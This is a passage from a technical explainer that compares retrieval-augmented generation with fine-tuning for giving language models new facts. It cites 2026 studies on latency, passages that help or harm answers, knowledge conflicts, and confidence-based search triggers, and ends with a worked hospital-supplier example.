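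2. Search. The system computes an embedding of the question and finds the passages with the most similar embeddings. Many systems also match exact words. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, a review, consider this often the safer choice for rare terms such as names and identifiers. A second model can then compare each candidate with the question and keep the best. The multi-hop paper fetched 20 candidates and kept four.
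3. Insert. The system places these passages in the model's input, next to the question, usually with an instruction to rely on them.
4. Answer. The model generates text as usual, but it now estimates p(answer | question, passages) instead of p(answer | question).

One search may not be enough. If someone asks which river flows through Lisk's birthplace, the search will probably find her entry but not the page about Varno, because the village isn't named in the question. Tang and colleagues describe newer systems in which the model directs the search itself. It could read that Lisk came from Varno, search for Varno, and stop once it has found the river. Each extra round adds a search and a pass through the model, so a single fixed search is still more efficient for simple questions.

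### Practical differences from training

Retrieval makes it much easier to change a fact. The developer replaces a document and re-indexes it, and the next answer can use the new version. Changing the same fact in the weights takes new examples, another training run and another round of tests. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) names expensive updates and untraceable sources as weaknesses of knowledge stored in weights. A retrieval system can show users the passage it found, although the model may not have used that passage in its answer.

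Retrieval also suits private documents. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls it the default pattern for companies whose models must answer questions about documents the vendor never trained on. A search system can check whether a user may see a file before passing it to the model. A model trained on the file has no such check, and any user might extract facts from it. Retrieval also works when a vendor keeps the weights closed, though the developer then has to send the passages to the vendor.

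Once trained, a model can answer each question faster than it would with retrieval. *Know Before You Fetch* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) estimates from timed runs that Qwen3-8B takes 107 milliseconds to answer a trivia question from its weights, 132 with one passage from Wikipedia and 201 with five. Searching for the five passages takes only 27 of the extra 94 milliseconds, and the rest is spent reading them and generating the answer. Saving 94 milliseconds per question would make up for a training run of five GPU-hours after about 190,000 questions, not counting the annotators' work and the tests.

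Retrieval can't make a model forget, since it doesn't change the weights, but a retrieved passage can still lead the model to get a question wrong that it would otherwise have got right. The damage from fine-tuning varies with the training data. *Industrial-Instruction* (2026) describes two versions of Qwen3-4B fine-tuned on questions and answers about Panasonic's technical reports. One lost about ten points on exam subjects related to moral reasoning. The other, whose training data came from a stronger model, improved in some areas of general reasoning without similar losses.

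Questions that draw on many facts are hard for both approaches. A retrieval system that adds five passages to the prompt can't count how many botanists in a dictionary came from villages. A trained model has all the facts in its weights, but the models that Dai and colleagues trained could rarely chain two of them. In a small pilot, *CRMA* (2026) compared a fine-tuned model of 1.1 billion parameters with a retrieval system built on the much stronger Gemini 2.0 Flash, using personal notes. The fine-tuned model was better at drawing inferences across notes, and in one collection it won all ten comparisons. The pilot is too small to settle much, but it is some evidence that retrieval isn't always better for personal text.

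### Direct comparisons

In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), two years before they published Knowledge-Instruct, compared retrieval with continued pretraining on 910 multiple-choice questions about current events. The January 2026 multi-hop paper repeated the comparison with harder questions. Its researchers collected Wikipedia's descriptions of events from 2024, later than the models' training data, and had two language models write more than 10,000 questions that require combining pieces of information. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Both papers tested a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters:

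| Method | Current events (2023 paper) | Multi-hop questions on 2024 events (2026 paper) |
|---|---|---|
| No added knowledge | 48.1% | 27.6% |
| Continued pretraining | 50.4% | 32.0% |
| Continued pretraining with paraphrases | 58.8% | Not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Not tested | 81.3% |
| Retrieval | 87.5% | 65.4% |
| Paraphrase training plus retrieval | 83.0% | Not tested |

Retrieval beat continued pretraining by a wide margin in both papers. In the earlier paper, a model trained on paraphrases did worse with retrieved passages than the original model did, so training may have made it slightly worse at using the passages.

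Supervised fine-tuning beat retrieval with 81.3%, but the comparison was uneven. The supervised model had an extra output layer trained to pick one of the four options, while the retrieval model had no such training and saw only three solved examples in its input. One language model wrote the training questions and another wrote the test questions, but both worked from the same event descriptions. The supervised model could therefore have learned the relevant facts, or how correct options tend to differ from wrong ones in machine-written questions.

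Two details make the second explanation more plausible. Supervised fine-tuning also raised accuracy on school science questions, which have little to do with recent events, from about 35% to 80%. The researchers also attached their LoRA adapters only to attention layers. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, training only those layers taught a model the question format but almost no new facts. This choice may also explain why continued pretraining did so badly. A fairer test would have all the models write their answers without seeing options, and would leave some months' events out of training to measure how much of the gain doesn't depend on knowing them.

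### Adding facts and drawing them out

Chen and colleagues also compared retrieval with their targeted fine-tuning, which trains on different material for mastered, confused and missing facts. The retrieval system gave five Wikipedia passages to a model without this fine-tuning. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B, both averaged over eleven question sets and for PopQA alone, which contains many questions about obscure subjects.

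| Method | Average | PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 25.76% | 14.50% |
| Targeted fine-tuning | 29.15% | 16.13% |
| Retrieval | 37.11% | 43.44% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 42.86% | 26.30% |
| Targeted fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 44.97% | 28.27% |
| Both stages, repeated | 48.29% | 31.67% |

Retrieval did much better than targeted fine-tuning, but reinforcement learning on verified answers did even better on average. Reinforcement learning alone raised the average by 17.1 points, and fine-tuning the model beforehand, which was supposed to add knowledge, raised it by only another 2.1.

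Reinforcement learning can reward a right answer only if the model produces it at least sometimes, so it is better at making the model recall stored facts reliably than at adding missing ones. The results fit this. On SearchQA, which was not used in the training data, accuracy rose from 51.8% to 78.4% after both stages, while retrieval reached only 54.1%. The model must already have held many of those answers, or had trouble putting them in the form the test accepted. On PopQA, training nearly doubled accuracy but left it 15 points behind retrieval, presumably because the weights don't hold many of those facts.

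Llama-3.1-8B is an exception, scoring 43.93% on PopQA after two rounds of both stages, slightly above its 42.73% with retrieval. It started from a higher score than Qwen, so it may have had more obscure facts to draw out, though the second round of fine-tuning could also have added some. Chen and colleagues didn't give retrieved passages to the models they had trained with reinforcement learning. If training mostly draws out stored facts and retrieval mostly supplies missing ones, combining them should work better than using either alone.

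### Missing and misleading passages

A retrieval system depends on its search. Dong and colleagues measured this by giving the same model the same questions with two sources of passages. One source was a small pool of candidates for each question, which usually contained the answer. The other was an index of 3.5 million Wikipedia passages. They counted how often five passages turned a wrong answer into a right one (rescues) and a right answer into a wrong one (harms):

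| Model, questions and source | Without retrieval | With five passages | Rescues | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA, small pools | 54.1% | 84.1% | 33.7% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA, Wikipedia | 54.1% | 55.5% | 14.7% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, Natural Questions, Wikipedia | 23.7% | 32.3% | 16.9% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, TriviaQA, Wikipedia | 68.2% | 61.6% | 9.2% | 15.8% |

The larger model did worse with Wikipedia than without it because it could already answer more of the questions, so there were more correct answers that a poor passage could turn into wrong ones. A developer with a small, well-organised set of company documents can expect results closer to the first row if the documents cover the questions.

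Poor passages can also make a model less certain. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) used Qwen3-8B to judge whether answers were correct, with and without search results. Retrieval raised the model's uncertainty on 14% to 29% of items, mostly where the results were only partly relevant or the sources disagreed. This added uncertainty is useful when it leads the system to decline. A clear but wrong passage is more dangerous, since the model may repeat the error.

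### When a passage contradicts the weights

The opposite failure occurs when a model ignores a correct passage because its weights favour another answer. *TokenMem* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models follow a passage that contradicts what they would otherwise answer, using passages that a language model wrote to support false answers. With ordinary retrieval, five models of 4 to 14 billion parameters followed the passage on 19% to 33% of easy science questions and 45% to 61% of medical ones.

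Yu and colleagues suggest that the passage and the question compete for attention. If S_K is the total weight that attention gives to the passage's tokens before scaling, and S_X is the total for all other tokens, the passage's share is

S_K / (S_K + S_X).

With S_K at 30 and S_X at 10, the passage gets 75% of the attention. If strong associations among the question's words raise S_X to 90, the passage's share falls to 25%, even though the passage is the same. TokenMem therefore gives passages a separate attention channel and trains a small adapter, partly on false passages, to use it. With this method, Qwen3-14B followed the passage on 83.5% of science questions, up from 19.1%, but its accuracy on news questions with truthful passages fell from 96.6% to 88.4%. A model that follows every passage will also repeat every mistake in the documents, so this training makes sense only for sources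 the developer controls.

Ignoring a false passage about easy science is arguably the right behaviour. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, avoided this problem by using true facts. They broke 1,500 multi-step questions on general knowledge, programming and mathematics into the single facts each one requires, and asked each model about every fact ten times. A fact counted as unknown if the right answer wasn't the most common. They then put the unknown facts straight into the model's input, with no search that could fail, and asked the full question. An answer passed only if it was correct and the reasoning agreed with every required fact. On the general knowledge questions, which use recent data from Wikidata, the pass rates were:

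| Model | No facts supplied | Missing facts in the input | Missing facts for 500 questions in the input | Fine-tuned on the missing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 12.5% | 13.1% | 14.2% | 12.7% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 4.5% | 83.6% | 22.2% | 4.8% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 10.3% | 77.7% | 51.5% | 10.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.9% | 70.8% | 70.8% | Not tested |

Supplying the facts in the prompt helped the Qwen and GPT models enormously but Llama hardly at all, a gap so large that the prompt may have suited some models better than others. Fine-tuning on the same facts helped none of them much, which is more evidence that models struggle to use facts learned through fine-tuning in longer chains of reasoning. The smaller Qwen models also did much worse when the input included facts for other questions, so a search that returns every loosely related fact can undo much of the benefit.

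Models sometimes reached the right answer through reasoning that didn't agree with all the supplied facts. Llama-3.2-11B got 34% of the final answers right with the facts supplied, but its reasoning agreed with all of them only 13% of the time. Feng and colleagues explain that a model can use a former president instead of the current one and still be right about where the president's spouse was born, if both spouses were born in the same place. Programming was even harder, and GPT-4.1-mini's pass rate rose only from 35.9% to 36.8%, because a model can know how a function works and still fail to write a working program.

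### Searching only when the model is unsure

Since retrieving passages takes time and can do harm, many systems search only when the model seems to need help. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists several triggers for a search, including low token probabilities, the model's hidden states, special tokens that a model learns to produce to start a search, and the popularity of the subject. All but the last rely on the model's own uncertainty, which is also used to select training questions.

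The best possible trigger would search exactly when a passage rescues an answer and never when it does harm. Dong and colleagues prove that such a trigger would beat the better of two fixed rules, always searching and never searching, by

min(rescue rate, harm rate).

A perfect trigger's accuracy would be the accuracy without retrieval plus the rescue rate, which equals the accuracy with retrieval plus the harm rate. The most a trigger could add over always retrieving is therefore the harm rate, which is 13.2 points for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA with Wikipedia. It is only 3.7 points with the small pools, where passages rarely do harm.

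In the Wikipedia case, a real trigger based on the probability of the model's first answer scored 5.1 points higher than the best rule that ignored the question and read at most two passages on average. It skipped the search for 61% of the questions. In two of the other three Wikipedia settings, the gain was about one point or less. The trigger also adds a delay, because the model has to answer once without passages before the system can decide whether to search. That takes 107 milliseconds, while retrieving and reading one passage takes 132, so the trigger saves time only if it skips at least 81% of searches.

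Training a model's confidence can improve its decisions about when to search. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), a fine-tuned model got 95% of the benefit of always searching on TriviaQA while searching for only 58% of the questions. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found that models trained to express doubt did better than two earlier methods that searched far more often. Models that were only prompted to report their doubt did badly.

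These successes come mainly from general questions. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-32B on three sets of medical questions. The last column shows how well the model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

| Questions | Without retrieval | Always retrieving | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
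| Medical licensing exam | 72.2% | 74.6% | 0.781 |
| General health and biology | 80.8% | 79.4% | 0.891 |
| Specialist medicine | 14.8% | 26.0% | 0.506 |

Confidence was no better than chance on the questions where retrieval helped most, though it worked well where retrieval hardly mattered. On the specialist questions, every version of the trigger did best when set to search every time. Measuring agreement across five answers to the same question didn't help either (an AUROC of 0.522), because the model tended to repeat the same wrong answer. Much larger models had similar trouble. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 41% of a sample of the specialist questions correctly, but its stated confidence was generally higher when it was wrong (an AUROC of 0.408).

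She and her colleagues recommend always searching in high-stakes medical use unless the developer has tested the trigger on similar questions. Their result is partly due to the difficulty of the questions. If a model gets 85% of them wrong, almost every question warrants a search, and even a good trigger could avoid very few searches. The low AUROC is more worrying because it means the developer also couldn't rely on confidence to decide which answers to check.

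### The same blind spot

In the hypothetical pool of 1,000 questions, a system that searches when the model is unsure would run 350 searches, none of them for the 150 questions the model gets confidently wrong. Uncertainty-based training leaves out the same 150 questions, so a developer who trains on the uncertain questions and uses retrieval for any that remain uncertain still has no safeguard against the confident errors.

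*Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) tests a trigger that passes uncertain questions to a larger model instead of a search engine. The trigger raised accuracy by up to 50 points for some pairs of models, though the size of the gains is uncertain because the tests used at most 50 questions per set. With Gemma3-1B, the trigger never fired because the semantic entropy was near zero on every question set, even though many of the answers were wrong.

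Retrieval doesn't always remove the problem. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026) examined the errors of systems that had already retrieved passages. With five sampled answers per question, at most 41% of the errors made with ordinary passage retrieval showed any disagreement. In the rest, all five answers agreed, so no measure of disagreement could have flagged them for another search.

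Feng and colleagues report that models are "rarely uncertain", because the share of right answers to a question was usually close to 100% or zero. They infer that a model is clearly aware of what it doesn't know. The data don't support this, since the share would be zero whether a model gave ten different wrong answers or repeated one wrong answer ten times, and only the different answers would trigger a search.

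A trigger can avoid the blind spot by using something other than the model's confidence. A hospital could run a search whenever a question mentions a drug, and a shop could do so whenever a question is about a price or stock level. Such rules are crude, but they work just as well when the model is confident. Disagreement with a second model can also trigger a search.

### Retrieve first, then train

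Developers who can run a search for every question can use retrieval to decide what to train on. They record the questions people ask and the passages the system finds. They then have the model answer the same questions without the passages and compare the results with its original answers. Where the answers differ, either the model lacks the fact or the passage led it to a wrong answer, and an annotator can find out which.

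This comparison can expose confident errors because it checks the model against a document instead of against itself. Suppose passages correct 120 of the 150 confident errors in the invented pool and make 25 of the 500 confident right answers wrong. An annotator would then find 120 errors by checking 145 disagreements. Checking 145 confident answers at random would find about 33.

The best candidates for training are facts that people need often and that rarely change. A fact that changes is a poor choice even if thousands of people ask about it. Once the weights hold the old version, the model may rely on it instead of the new document, so training has created a knowledge conflict. Facts that few people ask about can stay in the index, where they use almost no resources and can't interfere with other facts.

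The documents should remain searchable after training, to show users a source and to cover anything the model failed to learn. The developer should also test the trained model with retrieved passages, since Ovadia and colleagues found that paraphrase training lowered accuracy with retrieval from 87.5% to 83.0%. Alternatively, the developer can train the model only to use passages well, as TokenMem does, and leave all the facts in the index. Tang and colleagues also describe a hybrid in which each document has its own small set of weight changes, and the search selects which changes to merge into the model. This avoids long inputs but needs access to the weights and enormous storage.

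### Three facts, three choices

Suppose a company that supplies hospitals runs an assistant based on an 8-billion-parameter model. Its developers have to decide what to do about three facts.

The price of an infusion pump changes every few weeks, so it belongs in a database that the assistant consults for every question about prices, however sure the model is. Training the model on the price would be wasted effort, and the model might keep quoting an old price with confidence. If the search finds no current price, the assistant should say so. Developers can enforce this by checking that any price in the answer also appears in the retrieved record.

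The company's definition of a "closed transfer" hasn't changed in ten years, and staff rely on it every day. The developers should start with retrieval, which will work whenever someone uses the term. But a search may miss questions that depend on the definition without mentioning it, such as whether a nurse may reuse a particular connector. If the records show many such failures, the developers can train the model on paraphrases and questions that apply the definition, mixed with known facts of the same kind. They should keep the training only if the model gets better at new questions of this type. Saving time is a weaker reason to train, because skipping a 94-millisecond retrieval on 10,000 questions a day would save only about 16 minutes of computing.

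The third fact concerns the common misconception that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. If the model gives this answer in all ten samples, the question is never added to the training list and never triggers a search. The developers would find the error by checking a sample of confident answers or by comparing the model's answers with and without passages. They should then search a vetted medical reference for every question about causes of disease, since a search of the open web could return the same myth. They also need to check that the answer follows the passage, because the model may still repeat the myth it has read many times. The correct answer is stable and patients ask about it often, so it is also worth training the model on it in several wordings and testing related facts about joints. If the model still gives the old answer when a patient phrases the question differently,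 retrieval has to stay on for that topic.
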